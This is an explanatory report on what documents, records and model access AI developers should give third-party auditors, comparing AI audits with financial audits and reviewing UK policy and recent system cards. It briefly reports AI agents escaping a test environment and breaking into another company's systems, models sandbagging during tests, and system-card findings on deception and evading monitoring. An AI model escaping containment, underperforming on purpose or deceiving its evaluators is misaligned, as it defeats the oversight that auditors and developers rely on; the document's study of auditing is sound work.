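# What AI Developers Should Give Third-Party Auditors: Documents, Records and Access

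## Why outside auditors depend on what developers give them

In an AI audit, an independent outside party checks claims about an AI system, or about the company that built it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, a software vendor may claim that its hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, or a large laboratory may claim that its newest model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Most of the evidence for or against such claims is inside the company, in its test results, training records, logs of past failures and the model itself. An auditor can judge only the part of this evidence that the company lets them see. The handover list is the itemised list of documents, records and access that the company provides for one audit.

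### Developers, deployers, models and systems

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system and holds the records about it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot for its reception desk is a deployer, and the AI lab that trained the chatbot is the developer. Many companies are both because they sell or use the systems they build.

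A company that further trains another firm's model can show an auditor records of its own training runs but not of the original ones, because the original developer holds those records. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Their *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the most capable AI companies, counts a downstream company as a developer if it significantly extends what the model can do, by training it further or adding major features such as the use of software tools, but not if it only hosts a service on which customers do their own extra training.

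An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, and the prompts, filters, tools, monitoring and interface around it. The same model can behave differently in two systems. An engineer who relaxes a filter or switches on a new tool may change how easily people can misuse the product without changing the model. Strong controls can also keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. An auditor who receives only the model, or a test version of the system with different settings, may therefore reach conclusions that are correct for what was tested but don't apply to the product the public uses.

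### The parts of an assurance engagement

An auditor produces assurance, a justified statement about how far others can rely on a claim, made by someone who has examined evidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that the word comes from accountancy, and UK policy documents call the auditor an "assurance provider". The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ISAE 3000 is accountants' general standard for checking things other than past financial results. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) reproduces the full text.

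Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool wants outside confirmation of its claim. In the standard's vocabulary, the vendor is the responsible party, meaning the one answerable for what is being examined. The claim is a reported result, for example that selection rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points. The criteria are the benchmarks behind that result: which applicants count, over what period, and how large a difference is tolerable. The auditor gathers enough evidence of good enough quality and writes a conclusion for its intended users, perhaps employers considering buying the tool. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, according to *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. A company's own board can be that user when the company's managers run the operations being examined.

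Whoever hires the auditor is the engaging party. A regulator or a large customer can play that part, though the developer often does.

Auditors need clear criteria to know which records matter. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that an auditor can test whether selection rates stay within a defined tolerance under a named standard, but cannot audit the claim that a system "is fair". Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has an interest in concluding that accountancy's rules already suit AI audits. The argument also includes evidence that complicates this conclusion: when the European Union required audits of very large online platforms, the auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks and followed its own policies, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because hardly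 any agreed criteria existed for that. Without clear criteria, a developer cannot know what to hand over, and an auditor cannot easily say what is missing.

ISAE 3000 also requires auditors to expect, before accepting the work, that they can obtain the evidence they need for a conclusion. If the client's limits on the work would leave the auditor unable to reach any conclusion, the auditor must decline the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. AI evaluation has no equally settled rule. Brundage and colleagues describe a field of custom, mostly confidential contracts that let the developer substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

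### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance, neither of which amounts to certainty. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the auditor runs fewer tests or takes smaller samples, and so gives a more guarded conclusion. In the model wording of ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, "nothing came to our attention to indicate" that the claim is materially wrong.

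A listed company gets both kinds of assurance in an ordinary year. Its annual accounts get a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance. Its half-year figures get only a review, in which the same auditor mostly questions management and compares the numbers with last year's and with the industry average. This lighter check is defensible because the auditor already knows the company, has recently tested its controls, and can rely on double-entry bookkeeping, where every transaction appears twice and the two entries must agree. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet. There the auditor has no earlier audit to build on and few cross-checks, so asking management whether the figure looks right gives much less confidence.

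Most claims about AI, such as safety test results, lack the second entry that lets an auditor cross-check a company's accounts. A limited-assurance conclusion about an AI system may therefore justify considerably less confidence than the same wording about half-year profits, so readers need to know which records the auditor relied on.

Readers also tend to take an auditor's opinion as praise. In ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global explains that a reasonable-assurance opinion on an environmental report means that the company has reported its position appropriately, not that it is "incredibly green". A developer could likewise report accurately that its safeguards fail one time in five and receive a clean opinion on that report.

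### What an accountant asks for

Before a small charity's annual audit, the auditors send a list of what they need. *Preparing for the Auditor's Field Work*, a National Council of Nonprofits guide for American charities, lists the usual requests. The auditors want bank statements and a reconciliation that lists every outstanding cheque by number, date and amount. They also ask for the general ledger, paid bills, payroll tax reports, contracts and leases, grant award letters, board minutes, the accounting manual and the whistleblower policy. They usually come to the office and may interview staff and board members, whom the guide encourages to answer truthfully, even when the answer is "I don't know".

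Each item supports a particular line in the accounts. If the charity reports $40,000 in the bank, the statement shows the balance in the bank's records, and the list of outstanding cheques explains any difference. A grant letter shows that the grant is real and whether the funder restricted its use. Audit New Zealand, a public auditor, gives its clients a preparation file. The file's introduction, *How to use this tool*, describes the aim as "a clear trail of evidence" behind each item in the annual report.

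The charity's bank produced the statements and its funders wrote the letters, so the auditor could check with them whether a dishonest treasurer had forged any of these documents. An AI developer's auditor has few such outsiders to check with, because the developer ran the training, designed most of the tests, decided what counted as a failure and logged the failures.

### The information gap

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI systems had the same public access as any user. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

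Auditors can also depend on developers for money and goodwill. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most assessment organisations. An auditor that relies on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to please them, and Brundage and colleagues cite the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Philanthropic funding removes that pressure, but the evaluator still needs the developer's consent to see the next model, and may soften a finding to keep its access. Financial auditors face similar temptations, but they have the support of mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators, which AI evaluators mostly lack.

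Outside auditors may still depend on the developer even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation on those terms can still uncover a great deal, but it cannot easily pursue unexpected findings that fall outside the agreed questions.

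### Why developers hold back, and how they hand over too much

Trade secrets are the reason developers give most readily for limiting what they share, and the concern is legitimate. Training methods and data are valuable, and the data may contain personal information. Even ordinary access for sending queries to a model can expose secrets. Goyal and colleagues list studies in which outsiders used such access to work out features of a model's design, extract pieces of its training data, or train a cheaper imitation. But companies in many industries already show their secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues take this as proof that AI developers could do the same, for example by letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive papers, on site and under a non-disclosure agreement. That seems right for documents,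 but less obviously right for a copy of the model itself, since nobody can take back a stolen copy.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives further reasons why developers don't provide information, and these reflect less well on them. Firms put commercial delivery first, and gathering records for an auditor takes staff away from the next release. Some do not realise what risks their systems pose, so they see no point in the auditor's questions. Others never set up a practice of recording and storing information about their systems. Confidentiality terms do not solve this last problem. If nobody wrote down why the team changed a filter in March, even a willing developer has no record to give an auditor in October, so record-keeping has to begin long before the audit.

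A firm that does not know what an auditor needs may also give the auditor access to everything. The UK government warns that unnecessary access exposes the firm to security and privacy risks. Firms that fear these risks have another reason to share nothing.

More access does not always give auditors more assurance. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, and had automated auditors estimate how unequally each one treated two sets of people. More queries and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' inner workings did. But that access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who had swapped a model's real answers for others. These were toy models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large ones. Still, the result supports matching what developers provide to the question being audited.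 A developer checking for unequal treatment might reasonably offer an auditor more queries instead of deeper access.

### Publishing, reporting to a regulator, and confiding in an auditor

Arguments about openness often fail to distinguish between three ways of releasing information. One is publication, which lets anyone read the information, including rivals and criminals. The developer normally chooses what to include. Some omissions are sensible, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model to make a weapon would help someone trying to do that. But readers cannot tell whether the developer left something out for a good reason or for its own convenience, and many could not interpret the technical detail if they had it.

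A developer reports to a regulator because an enforceable law requires it, but the developer has to report only what the law covers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", a term the law ties to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in therefore triggered no mandatory report, according to Goyal and colleagues.

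An auditor receives information in confidence, usually under a contract, and cannot compel the developer to provide it. The auditor's leverage is that they can qualify their conclusion or refuse to give one. Because the information stays confidential, the developer can show the auditor things it would never publish, and the public gets an independent judgement on them without seeing them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done this in a small way. It read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then speak publicly about whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable, a question the developer could not have settled by publishing more.

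Government bodies do not always act as regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release, with the developers' agreement. Giving them access to a model is more like sharing information in confidence with an auditor than filing a legally required report, and the developer can decline next time.

Information can also pass between the three routes. Auditors can check a published safety claim, though the claim alone is poor evidence that it is true. A full audit report may go to the developer's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public reads a summary.

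### Four kinds of item

The accountant's request list and the AI auditor's contain the same four kinds of thing.

| Kind of item | In a charity's financial audit | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Accounting manual, financial policies | System card (the document a developer publishes at release about a system, its tests and its safeguards), limits on intended use, organisation chart |
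| Histories | Ledger, bank statements, board minutes | Change log, incident history, records of earlier tests |
| Access | Office visit, interviews with staff and board | Queries to the model, a view of its internals, interviews with staff |
| Signed statements | Management's confirmation that the accounts are complete | Management's confirmation of facts that the auditor cannot check directly |

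An auditor may need all four to check a single claim. Say a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. From a description, the auditor learns which filter should stop such requests. The change log shows that engineers loosened the filter in March and tightened it again in May. With access, the auditor can send their own requests with the filter on and off. But none of this would reveal an unfiltered version sold to one large customer. If the auditor cannot search for such a version, they must ask management to state in writing that none exists.

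## How the type of audit determines the list

A developer can work out what to hand over by starting from the claim and reasoning backwards:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Name the criteria, such as a standard, law, policy or numerical limit.
3. Ask what evidence could show that the claim is false.
4. For each piece of that evidence, name the record, access or person that would supply it, and how much detail the auditor needs.

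The vendor's claim that its hiring tool selects men and women at rates less than two percentage points apart could be false in several ways. The vendor may have calculated the rates wrongly, so the auditor needs the individual decisions as well as the final percentages. It may have dropped some applicants beforehand, such as those who abandoned the form halfway, so the auditor needs the raw records and the rules for excluding people. One customer may use a stricter cut-off score that few women reach, so the auditor also needs a list of customers and their settings. And if someone guessed applicants' sex from their first names, the auditor will probably learn this only by talking to the person who built the dataset.

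None of this requires a copy of the model. But if the vendor claims instead that the tool ignores sex and any proxy for it, such as a career break, the auditor has to find out what affects the scores. To do that, the auditor must at least be able to change one detail in an application and have the tool score it again.

The third step, asking what could undermine the claim, matters most because it leads to the tests that the system failed and the ones that nobody ran. If an auditor asks only for evidence that supports the claim, the developer will naturally send the tests that the system passed.

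How much detail an auditor needs depends on what they are checking. A developer can show an auditor a one-page summary of its safety tests, the full report, or every transcript. The summary may be enough to confirm that testing took place, but an auditor checking whether the developer scored the answers fairly needs at least a sample of the transcripts.

### What each type of audit needs

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around it hold, so the two need different set-ups. If a developer claims that its model cannot help someone build a weapon, the auditor has the best chance of disproving the claim with refusals and filters switched off, because a model may refuse to give help that it is capable of giving. If the developer claims that its filters stop such requests, the auditor needs the filters on, configured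 as they are for customers. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on capabilities, and increasingly on tendencies such as deception, but examined safeguards comparatively rarely.

Bias and performance audits compare measured results with a number, so they depend on data. In one example from the UK government, BSI, Britain's national standards body, examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets and measures bias using the standard ISO/IEC 24027. If a developer claims that its scan reader finds 95% of fractures, the auditor should also see evidence that the test scans were not in the training data, since the tool might otherwise have memorised them.

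In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy. If the policy requires a safety committee to approve each release after testing ends, a release dated before the last test would show a breach, and so would an approval from someone outside the committee. The auditor therefore needs dated test results, minutes and launch records, and interviews with staff who might have objected, but may hardly need the model. Homewood and colleagues (2025) discuss how such reviews could work, including which information reviewers could consider, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They think reviews would make developers more likely to follow their policies, but acknowledge that reviews cost money, put confidential information at risk and can damage a developer's reputation.

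A compliance review holds a developer to criteria that the developer wrote, and a weak policy is easy to follow. Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of leading companies with four categories of risk. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover that last category at all. An auditor who checks only compliance with those two laws has no reason to request records about emotionally dependent users, even if the developer has thousands of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use company policy, regulation and industry best practice together, which makes it harder for a developer to pass by writing a weak policy.

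In a legal conformity assessment, the criteria come from legislation. The law often names the documents too, which leaves less to negotiate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A certifier asks for policies, risk assessments, internal audit reports and evidence that somebody acted on them. A company can earn the certificate and still sell a system that performs badly, because the certificate covers the management process. In 2025 the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting its scheme for approving certifiers.

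An incident investigation often begins without a settled claim to test. The developer may have its own account of what went wrong, but the investigator should write down other possible explanations and look for records that would distinguish between them. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, the filter may have failed, or an engineer may have switched it off. The filter's logs and settings for that day could show which happened, if the developer stopped its routine deletion of logs in time. The developer should also preserve the version of the system that was running and let investigators test their explanations on it, which the researchers in the Hugging Face case could not do.

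| Type of audit | Typical claim | Source of the criteria | Most important requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | "The model cannot help make a weapon" | Agreed danger threshold | Queries with safeguards off; several versions of the model |
| Safeguard evaluation | "Our filters stop such requests" | Agreed failure rate | The system as customers get it; description of the filters; earlier failed tests |
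| Bias or performance audit | "Selection rates differ by under two points" | Technical standard or numerical limit | Individual results; test data; rules for excluding cases |
| Compliance review | "We followed our safety policy for this release" | The developer's own policy | Dated approvals and test results; minutes; staff interviews |
| Legal conformity assessment | "The system meets the law's requirements" | Legislation | The documents named in the law |
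| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | "We manage AI through a working process" | The standard | Policies; risk assessments; internal audits; proof of corrections |
| Organisation-wide safety audit | "The company keeps serious risks under control" | Company policy, law and industry practice | Inventory of models and systems; computing records; decision records; staff from several departments |
| Incident investigation | "This is what happened, and we have fixed it" | Questions set for the investigation | Preserved logs; the version then running; the staff involved; tests of the fix |

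### The UK's plan for an official map

The UK government wants an official guide to which audits need which information. As a starting point, the UK government's roadmap of September 2025 names five components of an AI system that auditors need information about:

- the boundaries of what the system does and how people may use it, for instance that a hiring tool only handles applications in English;
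- its inputs and outputs, such as the training data and the answers it gives;
- the algorithm behind the model, and the model's parameters;
- oversight and change management, which covers monitoring after release and any updates or repairs;
- documents about how the organisation manages and governs the system.

The roadmap adds that some audits need full access to a system's inner workings while others need only the relevant documents, but it does not specify which audits need which.

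The five components suit an audit of a single product, such as the hiring tool. They suit an organisation-wide audit less well because they don't obviously cover the company's other models, its computing hardware or interviews with its staff. The government's roadmap offers them only as examples, and a developer that treated them as a complete list would omit things that some auditors need.

The roadmap assigned the detailed work to a consortium, which the government launched nine months later, in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium. BCS describes five strands of work, including one to map the information that different types of assurance activity require and identify what stops auditors from getting it. The consortium is due to produce "requirements on information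 access" in its first year, and the results should feed into guidelines for firms that commission audits.

The consortium's core members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. No AI developer is a core member. Industry instead has an advisory group under the trade association techUK. This keeps developers from writing their own disclosure rules, but the consortium will need help from their engineers to learn which records exist.

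The consortium does not appear to have published its map by the end of November 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for a meeting on 28 September, describes the map as under way and lists the remaining "sticking points" as a topic for discussion. Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), dated 30 November, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" but mentions no finished map. If the first year runs from the launch, the consortium has until about June 2027.

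In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had commissioned the work. One of its units had been responsible for AI assurance, as Murray (2025), then a minister there, told Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but does not mention assurance. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that the business department took over AI growth and investment. Assurance could plausibly belong to either department. In September ministers admitted that a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department, and MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that they expected to assign them by the end of that month.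 techUK's September notice still named the abolished department as the consortium's supporter.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, provides some continuity. He now attends cabinet as AI minister (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*) and serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the AI Security Institute to anchor the British assurance market, though they accept that ministers would first have to widen its remit. They also describe how fragile the institute's own access to models is. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A published map would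 help British auditors ask for the right things, but like the institute they would still depend on developers' consent, because the roadmap promises only guidelines and a later look at ways to put them into practice.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors testing the same claim can rely on the developer's word to very different degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show that difference. Each higher level adds to the access the auditor has at the level below. The levels grade confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

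An AAL-1 audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and can switch the filters on and off. The auditor also sees the model's written reasoning and its logits, the raw scores used to choose each next piece of text. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although ordinary users can do much less. The developer also provides an overview of the safeguards, some internal information about the system and related decisions, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, and signed statements on matters such as how it trained the model. The auditor uses this access and information to run private tests for dangerous abilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interview key staff about who reports to whom.

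An auditor at this level could find that a developer had overstated how well its filters work. But the auditor would probably miss an unfiltered version sold to one large customer, because they would have little evidence beyond management's signed statement that no such version exists. AAL-1 is already achievable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a sabotage risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first examples.

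AAL-2 takes months at least and extends to the company's practices. The auditor gets grey-box access to the key systems and can remove and examine every safeguard. The developer also provides:

- samples of its training and testing logs, and part of the training data;
- records of how it divides its computing power among projects;
- its safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough;
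- records of governance decisions and earlier incidents;
- interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

With the material for an AAL-2 audit, the auditor can repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. The auditor can also look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its true ability during a test, and compare statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers use. Interviews and decision records help the auditor see where practice departs from policy. If the developer were secretly selling an unfiltered version of the model, the auditor would be more likely to discover it, because that version needs computing power and someone in the product team must have arranged the sale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if developers and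 auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

At both of these levels, auditors can detect honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. A developer that set out to deceive could choose which logs to sample and brief its staff before the interviews.

AAL-3 is meant to deal with that possibility. The lead auditor stays for several years, brings in many subcontractors, and may examine any area of concern. The developer gives white-box access to all its models, along with detailed logs and computing records whose origin the auditor can verify cryptographically. At AAL-4, auditors continuously verify the company's systems, hardware and governance, and can rule out deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues compare the resulting confidence to the confidence states would need for a treaty. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally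 feasible when they wrote.

The cost rises with each level because both sides commit more staff for longer, and an AAL-3 audit takes years rather than weeks. Automation may offset only part of this increase. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for every developer whose systems are within a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to it. They think a higher level is worth paying for where an audit error would do more damage or where a company has strong reasons to cut corners.

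Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would benefit from wider access and more demand for audits. That doesn't make the scheme wrong, and its distinction between catching errors and catching fraud is useful regardless. A better reason for caution is that each level combines the length of the audit, its scope and the depth of access, which need not increase together. The auditor of the hiring tool may need every individual decision from the past year but no access to the model's internals. Similarly, in the classifier experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries often helped more than deeper access. The levels work best for their original purpose of grading confidence in the safety and security of a whole company.

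### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing a whole company, even though most people only encounter one of its products, because an auditor can assess a product correctly and still misjudge the company's risk. They call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

The paper's clearest example is portfolio blindness. A leading developer rarely has only one model. It may have several checkpoints, research models that only employees use, previews for business partners, versions trained further for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might test the public chatbot thoroughly and correctly find it well controlled, while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. That finding becomes misleading when a minister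 or an insurer applies it to the developer as a whole.

Abstraction errors can also arise in other ways. The developer may change a system's settings after the audit, which is called configuration drift. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may cause harm once it can use software tools over many steps. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored models badly, in which case a thief could copy a model and run it without any of the filters the auditor tested.

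To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because training a model uses a great deal of computing power, so records of how a company allocates its machines can help the auditor find models that nobody mentioned. If the developer's inventory of models accounts for only two thirds of the computing power in use, the auditor can ask what the rest is used for. The explanation may be harmless, but if the company cannot explain the difference, that is a finding about its governance.

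The handover list for an organisation-wide audit should therefore start with that inventory, which should show who can use each model and system and which safeguards apply to it. Without the inventory, neither the auditor nor the reader can tell how much of the company the audit covered.

Brundage and colleagues also checked whether their four risk categories were broad enough, using the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every case except those that either did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems, such as accidents with self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is modest support, because the second exception depends on their own judgement of what is significant, and because the database includes only reported incidents,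 while misuse of an internal research model might never become public.

The case for auditing the whole company is strong when the claim is about the company, but much weaker when the claim is narrow. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI tool finds fractures in scans gains little from an audit of the vendor's computing hardware, and a small vendor could not afford one. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components if auditors present their conclusions in the context of the wider company. For the fracture tool, the auditor could name the version and settings tested and state that it examined no others.

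### Do fixed lists lead to box-ticking?

Critics can fairly object that a standard list makes an audit easier to prepare for. Developers who know which documents auditors will request can polish those and neglect everything else, while the auditor just checks that each one has arrived. Brundage and colleagues see a similar risk in financial auditing, where auditors who focus on procedure may miss company-wide problems. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. An auditor who accepts a developer's documents without testing them makes a similar mistake.

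The UK government had similar doubts when it considered certifying the procedures that AI auditors use, and it decided that the market was not ready. Auditors combine procedures differently for each client, best practice is still changing, and a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Time was also a concern. Certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and an AI developer may replace its model in that time. Many firms also stayed out of the scheme because of the cost.

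Auditors would not necessarily probe more deeply without a list. Under today's confidential contracts, outsiders can't know what a developer refused to provide. With a standard list, the auditor can report that the developer withheld a particular item, and readers can ask why. Developers also know in advance which records to keep.

A list can also be a minimum that auditors may go beyond. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to hack their systems, search creatively for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses into a serious one. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to work similarly, with a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and measures and can widen the scope when they find something.

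Suppose the list includes an incident register, and the developer sends one with four entries. A box-ticking auditor would only note that the register has arrived, while a better auditor would check for missing incidents by requesting customer complaints and the on-call engineers' messages from the same months. Those records weren't on the original list, so the contract has to give the auditor a right to ask for more. The developer may reasonably worry that this right has no limit, but it can ask the auditor to state which claim each additional record could disprove.

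## System cards and what they leave out

Auditors usually start with the system card because it is public. Recent cards can exceed 200 pages, but they mostly report results and conclusions, and auditors also need the records behind them.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 researchers began to propose standard documents for AI. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that list the characteristics of electronic components. A datasheet explains why its creators assembled the dataset, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned the data, and what it is suitable for. The same year a team at IBM proposed FactSheets, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes an AI service as the supplier sells it. Because a service may combine several models, the FactSheet covers the purpose, performance,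 safety and security of the whole.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. A model card is a short document that describes one trained model's intended uses, training and test data, and results. It reports the results by group because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups, such as older women.

For the hiring tool, a datasheet would describe the past applications the vendor used to train the model. A model card would give the model's error rates for men and women, and a FactSheet would cover the product that customers buy, including its security.

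In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues designed a set of documents for companies that audit their own systems before release. It includes an ethical review of the proposed use, a map of the people affected, an analysis of how the system could fail, test results, a plan for fixing problems and a file on the system's design history. Model cards and datasheets are also in the set, but many of the other documents record staff's concerns and decisions, which outside auditors also need to know and developers rarely publish.

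System cards came into use for large general-purpose systems, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. In principle a system card covers the filters, tools and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself, but developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a "model card" in the introduction. Google uses "model card", the older term, for the short overviews listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, and puts detailed safety results for its leading model in a separate report. Auditors therefore need to check what a document covers, whatever its title.

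### What three current cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. After a summary and a list of contents, the card has these parts:

| Part | What Anthropic reports | Pages |
|---|---|---|
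| Introduction | Training data, paid human raters, usage policy, how testing was organised | 3 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Weapons risk, ability to do AI research and alignment risk, judged against the company's own policy | 31 |
| Cyber | Hacking ability and the safeguards against misusing it | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 |
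| Agentic safety | Misuse of the model when it acts through software tools, and attacks on it | 13 |
| Alignment assessment | Whether the model deceives, cheats or evades oversight | 49 |
| Model welfare | The model's stated preferences and apparent distress | 27 |
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of coding, science, office work and other skills | 40 |
| Appendix | Interview questions and a blocklist used in one test | about 5 |

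OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, begins with a change log and a seven-point safety overview, followed by short sections on training data and use inside the company. It then reports how the model handles harmful requests, including those from under-18s, and resists attempts to get round its safeguards. The card also covers alignment, whether the model reasons about how it will be graded, and answers to health questions. OpenAI later added appendices on two related models and a new agent product.

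Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. The report starts with protections such as training, filters, account monitoring and restricted access. It then explains how Google assesses severe risks and covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, with a subsection on independent outside testing for each. Later sections cover the strength of the safeguards and loss of control, including how much of Google's AI research is now automated.

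All three companies give far more space to test results than to training data. Anthropic covers data and the training process in about a page, which names broad sources such as the public internet and data generated by other models. An auditor could not use that page to check whether test questions were also in the training data. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for the next version, released in November, and found no meaningful change in this part.

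Cards for smaller models can be much less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card (2026) for acceptable uses and more about limitations. The older card explains that Google can update its cards, so an auditor of the newer model needs dated copies of both.

### Why auditors test the card itself

A system card contains claims that the developer selected and wrote for the public, and it describes the system at a single point in time. Auditors should therefore test those claims against evidence from outside the card.

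Developers choose which tests to run and which results to report in a system card. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. OpenAI sensibly dropped two older tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. Both companies also report unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the previous model was, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. These admissions make the cards more credible, but readers still can't tell which other tests the companies ran and left out.

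Because system cards are written for the public, they also leave out detail, including some that would not be dangerous to publish. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that score, an auditor has no criterion for checking the judgement.

Developers do correct system cards after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had listed corrections by 11 June, including a revised description of some safeguards. OpenAI listed six updates to the Astra card in September. One of them, made 19 days after publication, corrected Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly.

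These revisions mostly improve the account of the model as it was at launch. The card may no longer describe the product six months later, after engineers have adjusted its filters. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures it originally published.

An auditor who cites a system card as evidence for the card's own claims is relying on the developer to vouch for itself. The auditor needs to check those claims against other evidence, as an accountant checks a charity's annual report against bank statements and grant letters. However, in a compliance review, a dated card is good evidence that the developer published one on time. A developer's admission that a safeguard failed also deserves more weight than a reassurance, because the developer had a reason to leave the failure out.

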